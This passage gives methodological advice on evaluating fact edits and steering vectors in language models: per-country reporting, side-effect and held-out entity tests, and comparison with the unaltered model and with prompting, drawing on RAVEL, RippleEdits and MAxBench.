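Studies should report success separately for each value, in this case each country, because an average over cities can hide complete failures. If 40 large countries supply 80% of the test cities, a method that works only for those countries can score 80% while failing for the other 118. Reliable figures for each country take a lot of data. Testing 20 cases for each of 158 countries requires 3,160 edits, and at a true success rate of 80%, each country's figure would still have a standard error of about 9 points.

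To check an edit for side effects, developers should list beforehand which related answers should change and which should stay the same, then test both lists. They should also count how often all the answers are right in the same case, since this can't be worked out from the separate averages. If an edit changes the country in 80% of cases and preserves the language in 80%, it could do both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of cases. Developers should test other entities too, because an edit meant for Paris can also change answers about Lyon.

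Tests of a steering vector should include entities that were not used to fit it. In RAVEL, swaps of a laureate's country of birth worked far less often for people outside the training data. A stricter test holds out every entity that shares a value, such as every city in Peru. A weight edit concerns one named entity, so the equivalent test is to question the model about that entity in new wordings, under its other names and in the reverse direction.

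Editing and steering results are easier to interpret when compared with the unaltered model and with prompting. The unaltered model has no side effects, so *Precise Localization of Memories* disregards good scores for preserving other facts when the edit itself rarely succeeds. Stating the new fact in the prompt did better than changing weights on RippleEdits, and asking for the desired output did better than steering in three of MAxBench's four models.
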